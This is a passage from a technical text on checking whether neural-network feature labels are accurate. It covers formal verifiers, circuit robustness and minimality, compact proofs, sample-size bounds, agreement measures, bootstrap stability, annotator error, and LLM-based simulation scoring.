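Suppose a feature in an image network has the label "shows a bridge" and fires on a photo of a bridge. Changing each brightness value in the photo by at most 1/255, one step in an ordinary image file, makes no visible difference, so all the pictures within this range also show a bridge. A verifier can therefore check the label on this small region without a formula for "bridge". Under reading (b), that the feature fires whenever the concept is present, the label implies that the feature fires on the whole region. For a region of the same size around a photo without a bridge, reading (a) implies that the feature never fires.

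A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, the resulting set contains more than 10^1465 images. A single proof can cover all of them, even though there are too many to test one by one.

Verifying a ReLU network is still NP-hard in the worst case when the inputs are restricted to those within a fixed distance of a given image. The NP-hardness proof already uses such a restriction. It allows pixel values from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 1/2 of the corresponding pixel in a uniformly grey image. On many trained networks, however, two methods find proofs in reasonable time.

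### Exact search

Take a network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A feature has activation y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25 and fires when y is above 0. The given image is (0.5, 0.5), and the region contains all images within 0.5 of it, so each pixel can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The claim is that the feature fires on every image in the region.

An exact solver looks for a counterexample, an image in the region with y ≤ 0. It goes through four steps:

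1. Replace the ReLUs with linear conditions. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative here, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The difference u = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU may be on or off. The solver requires only that h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ u and h₂ ≤ (u + 1)/2. The last condition is the straight line through the ReLU's values at u = −1 and u = 1. The correct value of h₂ always meets these conditions, but so do some incorrect ones.
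2. Find the smallest y with a linear program. The answer is −0.25, at x₁ = x₂ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5. A minimum above zero would have proved the claim at once.
3. Run the real network on this image. It gives h₂ = 0 and y = 0.25, so the image is not a counterexample.
4. Split on the ReLU that had the wrong value. If u ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂ + 0.25. If u ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.25. In both cases y is at least 0.25, which proves the claim.

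In a larger network, each case may need further splits, so the number of cases can grow exponentially, and solvers try to avoid checking most of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one program, NeuralSAT, that uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off ReLUs leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. Even so, exact solvers that rely on logical constraints or integer programming work only for small and medium-sized networks.

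### Bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids solving linear programs. In its simplest form, it calculates an interval for each unit from the intervals of the units before it. For example, the lower bound on y is the lower bound on h₁ minus the upper bound on h₂, plus 0.25. The table shows the intervals for two regions around the image (0.5, 0.5).

| Quantity | Images within 0.1 | Images within 0.5 |
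|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −1 to 1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 1 |
| y, from the intervals | 0.85 to 1.45 | −0.75 to 2.25 |
| y, true range | 1.05 to 1.45 | 0.25 to 2.25 |

The intervals prove that the feature always fires in the smaller region. It also always fires in the larger region, but the intervals can't prove this. An activation of −0.75 would require h₁ = 0, which means that both pixels are black, and h₂ = 1, which means that the first pixel is white. The intervals allow this impossible combination because they don't account for the fact that both units depend on the same pixels.

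Linear bounds keep track of the pixels. Instead of a number, each unit gets a weighted sum of the inputs as its upper or lower bound. Since h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2,

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + 0.25 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.25.

The right-hand side is at least −0.25, the same value that the linear program found. This is an improvement on −0.75 but still doesn't decide the claim. (If h₂ had a positive weight in y, the method would need a lower bound for it. Any line αu with α between 0 and 1 is a valid one, and programs adjust α to get the best final bound.)

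Branch and bound combines bound calculations with the case split from exact search. It splits on whether x₁ − x₂ is positive and recalculates the bounds for each half, which gives y ≥ 0.25 in both. The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can work on many cases at once. The method is complete if the program can keep splitting until every ReLU is settled, but with a time limit it can end without an answer. For networks with few inputs, some programs split the region into smaller boxes instead of splitting on ReLUs.

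### Circuits that work on a whole region

The same programs can check circuits, the parts of a network that researchers think produce a behaviour. In the example, one possible circuit keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to zero. On the image (0.5, 0.5), h₂ is already zero, so the circuit and the network both output 1.25, and a test on this image finds no difference. On images within 0.1 of it, h₂ can reach 0.2, so the outputs can differ by up to 0.2.

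In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan define two guarantees that rule out such surprises:

- A circuit is input-robust if its output differs from the network's by at most δ on every input in the regions around the given images. The removed components stay at fixed values, such as zero.
- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on the given images themselves stays within δ of the network's, whatever values the removed components take from those they could have on inputs in the region.

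The example circuit is input-robust for δ = 0.2 but not for δ = 0.1. It is also patching-robust for δ = 0.2, because the removed unit h₂ can take any value from 0 to 0.2, and this changes the circuit's output on (0.5, 0.5) by at most 0.2.

Verifiers typically check claims about a single network, so Hadad and colleagues stack a copy of the circuit on the complete network to form one combined network. To check input-robustness, they give both parts the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. To check patching-robustness, they give the circuit a given image and the complete network any input from the region. The components missing from the circuit take their values from the complete network.

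To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and go through its components one at a time, removing each one if the remaining circuit still passes the check. They compared two checks of input-robustness, one that tests the circuit on sampled inputs and one that uses the verifier α,β-CROWN. The networks were image classifiers and similar vision models from earlier verification research, and the region sizes followed those of the verification competition. Components were single neurons in the digit network and, in the other networks, convolutional filters, which detect one local pattern across an image. The table gives averages over 100 circuits per dataset.

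| Dataset | Time, sampled | Time, proven | Components, sampled | Components, proven | Sampled circuits that were input-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 0.2 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.1 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% |

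All circuits from the second method were input-robust by construction, because the search removes a component only if the resulting circuit passes verification. Their robustness is therefore less informative than their size. The guarantee required at most about three extra components on average. The low robustness figures for sampled circuits are weaker evidence against those circuits than they seem, because a circuit fails if there is one bad input anywhere in the region.

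The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting removed components to zero or to their average were patching-robust. The proven circuits were about the same size, except on the digits, where they were smaller (17 neurons, compared with 19 or 20). Finding a proven circuit took between three minutes and an hour and a half.

### Four notions of minimality

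A circuit that passes the check may still contain unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards of minimality with a toy network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. A circuit must match this output on all four inputs.

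- A quasi-minimal circuit, the kind that a fast binary search finds, has at least one component that it cannot lose. {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} qualifies because it fails without v₁.
- A locally minimal circuit fails if it loses any single component. {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies, although removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves a working circuit.
- A subset-minimal circuit contains no smaller working circuit. {v₂, v₄} qualifies, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂ and neither component is enough alone.
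- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of all working circuits. Here it is {v₁}.

Removing components one at a time can get stuck at {v₁, v₂, v₃}. This cannot happen if the check is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. In the toy network, {v₁} works, but adding v₂ breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that checking input- and patching-robustness together is monotonic if the patching region contains the input region and any combination of values that the components can take separately also counts as possible. A single pass through the components then gives a subset-minimal circuit.

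To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues use sets of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. If every working circuit needs v₁ or v₂, and every one needs v₂ or v₃, then {v₂} is the smallest set that meets both requirements. No working circuit can be smaller than this set, so if the verifier approves the set as a circuit, it is the smallest possible. They listed only requirements with up to three components, but in some runs this was enough to prove that a circuit was as small as possible.

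### Understanding and proof length

α,β-CROWN needs no explanation of how a network works. An explanation might still make proofs shorter, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, were the first to test this. They restricted the inputs by choosing a small task, finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This leaves 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

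Each of the 151 transformers trained on the task has a single attention layer and no feed-forward step. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention, and the transformer copies it to the output.

The researchers used this explanation to develop 102 proof strategies. Each is a calculation on the weights whose result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

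| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Treat parts of the network separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For (10, 30, 50, 20), it keeps the largest number, 50, and the last one, 20, and combines them with either 10 or 30. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all these simplified inputs, it is right on the original. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

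The third proof avoids checking combinations of three numbers. It calculates the worst effects of two parts of the network separately and adds them, even if no input produces both. As with interval bounds, this loses information. The refinement recovers some of it by separating a part's average effect from the variation around that average, and assuming the worst only about the variation.

Shorter proofs tended to use more of the explanation. Among proofs of similar length, those for networks that matched the explanation more closely tended to give better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, because an inaccurate explanation leads to a weak bound and a complicated one makes the proof long.

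The main obstacle is small errors that have no known structure. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices, and replacing this product with a very simple matrix causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became useless. A deep network has many more steps in which errors can combine this way.

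Later work has stayed with small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) proves how a ReLU layer, which the transformers of Gross and colleagues lacked, contributes to modular addition. Wu, Jaburi and co-authors applied compact proofs to networks trained on group operations, of which modular addition is one example. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still thought that verifying large, general systems would require understanding well beyond what current interpretability could provide.

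### The largest networks verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition is the best evidence of what verifiers can do without such explanations. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven took part in 2026. The organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost and set a time limit for each claim.

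The largest network in 2026 was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN, which won overall, proved all 18 claims about it. Some allowed a single pixel to change, and others allowed all 150,528 input values to change. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their solver have about 13,000 parameters. Verifying claims about them originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three programs now settle all 186 claims, with a limit of about two minutes per claim.

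One of the competition's benchmarks encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much like the feature A(x) in the earlier hardness proof. Four programs gave the right answer for every formula. This is compatible with NP-hardness, since random formulas of this size are often easy for modern solvers.

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. In tests on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 claims within 1,000 seconds each. The failure rate for one network was 14%.

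Transformers are even harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers for classifying photos have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims about them. The designers had removed the easiest claims, so the rate on ordinary images would be higher. Another program, ACT, reported that all 200 claims were true. But the designers had also removed most claims for which they could find counterexamples, so a program that called every claim true might have scored just as well. On other benchmarks, the organisers recorded ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples for ACT.

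A reported proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it, and Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer for eight of the 13 programs, including the winner. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote mostly with an AI model in two months, came second with no recorded wrong answers. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding would remain a problem even then, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one program could prove a claim and another could refute it, with both correct under the rules. In 2026, a counterexample had to lie exactly within the input region.

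For language models, verifiers can handle individual layers but not yet whole models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether the active features of a sparse autoencoder stay active when synonyms replace words in a sentence. This matters for labels because a feature labeled "mentions of a bridge" should keep firing if the sentence still mentions one. They collected the activations that the rewritten sentences produce at one layer of GPT-2, and defined the region as these activations and everything between them.

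Of the 20 most active features on a sentence, only two or three could be proved to stay among the most active throughout the region, even after the autoencoder was retrained to be easier to verify. The labels may not be the only reason for this low number. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym. The region also includes activations that no sentence produces.

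### From a region to all inputs

A photo of the same bridge taken from one metre further left differs from the original by far more than 1/255 in many pixels, so it lies outside the region. Proofs around 1,000 photos cover 1,000 tiny regions, and a new photo will almost never fall into any of them.

The proofs are also consistent with many other labels. A feature that provably fires on 1,000 photos of bridges and all tiny variations of them might respond to bridges, to steel structures or to anything outdoors. Telling these apart requires examining other kinds of photo, which the proofs don't cover.

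The specification problem returns for larger regions. If the pixels can change enough, some pictures in the region no longer show a bridge, and the verifier needs a concept function to identify them. In text, changing one word is enough, since replacing "city" with "dentist" in "the city's new bridge" makes the phrase refer to a dental bridge.

If a network has few inputs, the region can sometimes include every possible input. One benchmark in the competition uses small networks, with two to six inputs, that check whether a control system is safe. Its claims cover all states within the system's limits, and three programs settled all 12 claims. For networks with many inputs, even a very large number of local proofs may miss the only counterexamples. For example, feature B from the 3-SAT construction can violate its label near only one of 2^100 black-and-white patterns, so proofs for all images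 within 0.1 of a million random images would almost certainly miss the error.

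## Estimating a label's accuracy from samples

Random sampling leaves almost every input unchecked, but unlike proofs for small regions, it gives an estimate of how often a label is wrong across all inputs. It therefore suits reading (d), that the feature and the concept usually agree on inputs from a stated distribution D.

### How many inputs are enough

Suppose a researcher draws n texts independently from D, runs the network on each one and decides whether it mentions a bridge. Let p be the true disagreement rate, the probability that the feature and the concept disagree on a text from D. The researcher's estimate p̂ is the share of the n texts on which they disagree. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error:

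P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The proof starts with overestimates. Let T be the number of disagreements minus its expected value, np. For any s > 0, the estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when exp(sT) ≥ exp(snε). A positive quantity can't often be many times its average, so the probability of this is at most the average of exp(sT) divided by exp(snε). Because the texts are independent, the average of exp(sT) is a product of n averages, one per text, each at most exp(s²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snε). This bound is smallest when s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for underestimates, and adding the two gives the factor 2.

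Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating a label's accuracy to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400, inputs. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many, but raising the confidence to 99.9% only about doubles the number.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights or the number of possible inputs, so the same 18,400 inputs are enough for a network with 300 neurons and for the largest language model, though each run takes more computation on the larger network. They are also enough for the encoders whose labels no algorithm can check in general.

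This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the estimate may miss a small rate of disagreement. For the image feature B with a single satisfying assignment, a sample will almost certainly contain no disagreement. The researcher can then correctly conclude that the rate is below 0.01, but can't conclude that the label is always right.

### Choosing the best of many labels

The formula assumes that the researcher chose the label before drawing the sample. Labelling methods usually compare a neuron with many concepts and keep the one that matches best, which favours labels that happen to do well on the sample. Suppose each of 1,000 candidate labels is right on 90% of inputs and their errors are independent. On a sample of 100 inputs, there is an 86% chance that at least one label is right on 98 or more.

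Yan and colleagues deal with this by treating neuron identification as roughly the inverse of machine learning. Training searches many networks for one that matches human labels on the training data, while neuron identification searches many human concepts for one that matches a given neuron on a probing dataset, the sample used for the comparison. In both cases the best match on the sample may do worse on new data, and learning theory already has tools to bound the difference.

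Let C be a finite set of concepts, and let r(δ) be an error that the estimate for a single concept exceeds with probability at most δ. For accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree, Hoeffding's inequality gives

r(δ) = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all the concepts in C are simultaneously within r(δ/|C|) of their true values. The proof uses a union bound. If each of 1,000 estimates is too far off with probability at most 0.00005, the probability that at least one is too far off is at most 0.05. Because the guarantee covers every concept, it covers whichever one the method picks.

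With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidate concepts and 95% confidence, the error in each accuracy estimate is at most √(ln(40,000)/20,000), or about 0.023. The bound would be 0.014 for a single concept chosen in advance and 0.030 for a million candidates. The chosen concept is at most 0.046 less accurate than the best candidate, since its estimate may be 0.023 too high and the best candidate's estimate may be 0.023 too low.

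A simpler method is to choose the label on one half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other half. With 5,000 inputs for the measurement, the error is 0.019, which is smaller than 0.023 and doesn't depend on the number of candidates. This also works when a person or a language model writes the label freely and there is no finite set of candidates to count. However, it doesn't show that the chosen label is close to the best one. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) recommend keeping the two datasets separate. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) chooses a feature's concept on one part of the text and judges it on another.

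The union bound can greatly increase the margin of error when there are many candidates. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and use samples to bound the model's average prediction loss. They don't address what individual features mean. They need no union bound if they first fix the set of features using separate data. They also give a version that holds for every set of the same size. There are more than 10^1,600 ways to choose 1,000 features out of 16,384, and with 10,000 samples this raises the margin of error to more than 0.4 times the range of the loss.

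### Five measures of agreement

Accuracy is only one way to compare a neuron with a concept. Yan and colleagues give rates for five measures, all of the form √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of inputs that count towards the measure:

- Accuracy uses all n inputs.
- Precision is the share of inputs with the concept among those on which the neuron fires, so it measures reading (a). Here m is the number of inputs on which the neuron fires.
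- Recall is the share of inputs on which the neuron fires among those with the concept, so it measures reading (b). Here m is the number of inputs with the concept.
- IoU (intersection over union) takes the inputs on which the neuron fires or the concept is present, and measures the share on which both are true. Here m is the number of inputs with at least one of the two.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random input without it. If the concept has frequency ρ, then m = nρ(1 − ρ).

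The differences are large for rare concepts. In the earlier example from Yan and colleagues, where the concept has frequency 0.001, a sample of 10,000 inputs contains on average 10 with the concept and 9,990 without it. The neuron fires on an average of 9 of the inputs with the concept and 491 of those without it. The table gives the errors for 1,000 candidate concepts at 95% confidence.

| Measure | True value | Inputs that count (m) | Error |
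|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| Precision | 0.018 | 500 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 10 | 0.73 |
| IoU | 0.018 | 501 | 0.10 |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.93 | 10 | 0.73 |

An error of 0.73 makes the estimate useless, because AUROC lies between 0 and 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 530,000 inputs. If the concept were present in 10% of inputs, the error with 10,000 inputs would be only 0.08.

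Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They drew 1,000 random datasets of each size and recorded the 95th percentile of the estimation error. Accuracy had the smallest error for this rare concept and for one with a frequency of 5%. For the rare concept, recall and AUROC had much larger errors than precision and IoU. In a second simulation, they chose the concept that appeared best among 1,000 with frequencies between 0.0001 and 0.1, then compared it with the true best. For every measure, the gap between the two shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it took about four times as many inputs.

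### What a high score verifies

Someone who reports this neuron's 95% accuracy with a margin of 0.023 has verified reading (d) but learned almost nothing about reading (a), because the precision is under 2%.

High accuracy guarantees high precision only if it is extremely high. The share of firings without the concept can be as large as

(1 − accuracy) / P(neuron fires).

For a neuron that fires on 5% of inputs, 90% precision is guaranteed only if the accuracy is at least 99.5%. For one that fires on 0.1% of inputs, as an autoencoder unit might, the accuracy has to be at least 99.99%.

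Estimating precision directly takes fewer judgements. The researcher runs the network on many inputs and judges only those on which the neuron fires. If the neuron fires on 0.1% of inputs, estimating a single label's precision to within 0.01 takes about 18.4 million runs but still only 18,400 judgements. Recall is harder to estimate because running the network doesn't reveal which inputs contain the concept. If 0.1% of inputs contain it, someone may have to judge 18.4 million inputs to find enough that do. Templeton and colleagues had this difficulty in measuring how often their bridge feature missed a bridge.

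Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures by taking a concept's correct annotations and either randomly removing half of the positive ones or doubling their number by adding random ones. A good measure should give both altered versions a lower score. Suppose a neuron fires exactly when a concept is present, and the concept appears in 0.1% of inputs. Doubling the positive annotations lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999, but lowers IoU from 1 to about 0.5.

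On real neurons, accuracy fell noticeably in only 24% of the tests with missing annotations and 70% of those with extra ones, while IoU did so in 94% and nearly 100%, respectively. AUROC usually detected missing annotations but often failed to detect extra ones. Besides IoU, only four measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most inputs neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept, and all of them count as agreement, which largely explains both why accuracy is easy to estimate and why it fails these tests.

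Dividing by a concept's frequency can create new problems. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* considers a score that divides a token's frequency among a feature's firings by the token's overall frequency. If the feature fires on every occurrence of a rare token, the score equals the total number of tokens divided by the number of firings. A feature that fires ten times in a million tokens then scores 100,000, whether the token accounts for all ten firings or only one.

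The threshold for firing also limits what a score covers. Yan and colleagues count the top 5% of activations as firing in their simulations. But Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's effect on the network, and that the inputs causing lower activations are often very different from those causing the highest. So a label can have high precision above the threshold and still describe little of what the neuron does.

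### Resampling to test stability

A different sample might have led to a different label. Yan and colleagues measure this with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. It draws 10,000 images with replacement from the original 10,000, so some appear several times and others not at all. They then run the labelling method on K such datasets.

They use the results to build a set of possible concepts, adding the most frequent winners first until the set accounts for at least a chosen number of runs, such as 95 out of 100. If "bridge" won 70 runs, "viaduct" 20, "river" 7 and "boat" 3, the set would be "bridge", "viaduct" and "river".

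Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. It requires that this concept is among the candidates and that its true similarity to the neuron exceeds every other candidate's by at least a margin Δ. If every estimate is within Δ/2 of its true value, the right concept wins. For accuracy on a fresh sample, the probability that this fails is at most

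q = 2|C| exp(−nΔ²/2).

With 10,000 images, 1,000 candidates and Δ = 0.05, q is about 0.007. With Δ = 0.03 the formula gives 22, so there is no guarantee. Nobody knows Δ in practice, because calculating it would require the true similarities.

For K = 100 and a set that accounts for 95 runs, the theorem's bound is the probability that at most four of 100 independent runs fail, which is 99.9% for q = 0.007. (The last line of the proof gives a different formula.) But the runs are not independent, because they all use the same 10,000 images. If these include too few bridges over land, most runs may choose "river". If 100 independent runs each had a 50% chance of failing, the probability of 95 or more failures would be below 10^−22, but resamples of one misleading dataset could easily fail that often. The proof therefore doesn't establish the claimed coverage, but the counts are still a useful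 measure of how much a label depends on the particular sample.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to two labelling programs on three kinds of image network. Network Dissection compares neurons with annotated images, and CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The table gives averages over neurons.

| Network | Program | Runs won by the most frequent concept | Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs |
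|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 28% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 54% | 5.6 |

Some of the variation may be harmless, because two winning concepts can mean nearly the same thing. CLIP-Dissect also chose more abstract concepts, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". A hundred resamples added about 30% to its running time on ConvNeXt, because the network computes its activations only once.

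Stable labels can still be poor. Network Dissection was most stable on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Network Dissection's labels for neurons in the same architecture had an average correlation of only 0.03 with the neurons' activations, compared with 0.18 for CLIP-Dissect. Part of the reason may be that Network Dissection was designed for a different type of network.

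### Labels chosen after seeing the data

The union bound requires the researcher to fix the set of concepts before looking at the sample. Suppose none of the 1,000 candidates fits well, so the researcher studies the errors, thinks of "suspension bridge at dusk" and tests this label on the same images. The set now effectively includes every concept the researcher might have thought of. Nobody can count those, so the researcher needs new images to test the new label.

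Letting the results decide when to stop sampling causes a similar problem. A researcher who checks the estimate after every hundred inputs and stops as soon as it looks good has many chances to stop on a lucky result, so the true confidence is below 95%. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes tests that remain valid whenever the researcher stops, but they test whether a feature is causally necessary for an output, not whether its label is accurate.

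Checking many features also creates more chances for error. If each estimate has 95% confidence, up to 819 of 16,384 can be expected to miss their stated margin. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) criticises the usual ways of validating features because they give no guarantee about the share of false findings. By a union bound, about 67,000 inputs are enough to estimate the accuracy of one fixed label for each of the 16,384 features with an error of 0.01. The network computes all the features in one run per input, but someone would have to judge every label on every input, which is about 1.1 billion judgements.

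### Dependent samples and other distributions

Researchers often take many passages from the same document, and neighbouring passages tend to share a topic. Suppose 18,400 passages come from 100 books, and within each book the feature and the concept agree on every passage or on none. The sample then contains only 100 independent results, and the error is 0.14 instead of 0.01. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal cut their text into sequences and sample them at random from the whole dataset. This avoids the problem, but the guarantee then applies only to text like that in the dataset.

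A model's users may write text very different from the samples used to test a label. In the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the same BERT neuron seemed to respond to song meanings in one collection of text and dated events in another. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the ranges of each neuron's ten highest activations in different collections, and only 38% of the pairs of ranges overlapped. A threshold that selects the top 5% of activations in one collection may therefore select a different share in another.

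Sampling more texts from D doesn't help with this. If dental bridges occur in one text in 10,000 in D and are the only cause of disagreement, the label is 99.99% accurate. On a dentist's website where a fifth of the pages mention them, it is 80% accurate. A guarantee can carry over if the change is limited. If no kind of text is more than ten times as common in use as in D, the disagreement rate in use is at most ten times as high. But D may lack some kinds of text. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron that seems to detect cloudy areas in chest X-rays but responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. In a sample from that hospital, the label could look almost perfect.

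### Errors in the concept function

A researcher who samples inputs still has to decide whether each one contains the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues paid online workers to do this for images with clear concepts such as "lizard", and found that about 13% of the workers' answers were wrong.

This error rate can severely distort the measured recall for a rare concept. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a lizard and a neuron fires on exactly these. If workers mislabel each image with 13% probability, they would mark about 9 of the lizard images and about 1,300 others as showing a lizard. The neuron's measured recall would be less than 1%, although its true recall is 100%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias caused by labeling errors.

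Asking several workers about each image helps. Oikarinen and colleagues combine the answers using Bayes' rule, with a prior probability of 1% in one version. If two workers see a lizard, the odds that the image shows one start at 1 to 99 and increase by a factor of (0.87/0.13)², or about 45, which makes the probability 31%. A third yes raises it to 75%. The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so it doesn't help when a gecko-shaped toy fools all of them.

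Oikarinen and colleagues also reduce the number of images to judge. Ninety images drawn uniformly have a 91% chance of containing no example of a concept with a frequency of 0.1%. They therefore draw an image more often if the neuron responds strongly to it and SigLIP, an image model that takes little compute to run, detects the concept. To correct for this, they give such images less weight, so an image with 50 times the usual chance of selection counts one fiftieth as much. This method reached the same error as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

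With both improvements, they evaluated 1,000 neuron-label pairs for $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. The best of five labelling methods reached an average correlation of only 0.19 between labels and activations, although workers' remaining errors may have lowered the figure. Having three workers judge one label on every image in the dataset would have cost about $600, which helps explain why many researchers use a language model as the judge.

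## Automated tests of labels in language models

When a language model judges whether texts fit a label, it serves as the concept function c. This makes it practical to test thousands of labels. The tests differ in which texts the judge receives and what it has to predict, so they check different readings of a label: that the feature fires only on the concept (a), whenever the concept is present (b), in exactly those cases (c), or usually in those cases (d), or that it has the predicted effect on the output (e).

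### Predicting activations from a label

Bills and co-authors introduced the first such test, simulation, in 2023. GPT-4 read texts on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was active and wrote a label. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the label and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s, over all tokens in the test texts:

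r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. Suppose a neuron has activations 0, 2, 3 and 9 on the tokens "The Golden Gate Bridge", and the simulation predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10. The score on these four tokens is 0.95, and doubling every prediction would not change it.

Simulation comes closest to reading (d), although it uses graded activations instead of yes-or-no values. Its distribution of texts is also unusual. Bills and co-authors used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random.

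Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recalculated the scores for 400 of these neurons and got an average of 0.160. A rule that ignores the label and predicts 1 on every token of the five strongest texts, and 0 everywhere else, scores 0.227. A simulator can therefore score higher than GPT-4 did without distinguishing between tokens in the same text. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 cheated, because GPT-4 did not know which texts were the strongest and Chen chose the rule after seeing the data.

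Labels with high scores can also be inaccurate. The 300 labels that Huang and colleagues found so inaccurate all had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Among these labels, the correlation between simulation score and accuracy in Huang and colleagues' test was −0.1, although the narrow range of scores may partly explain this.

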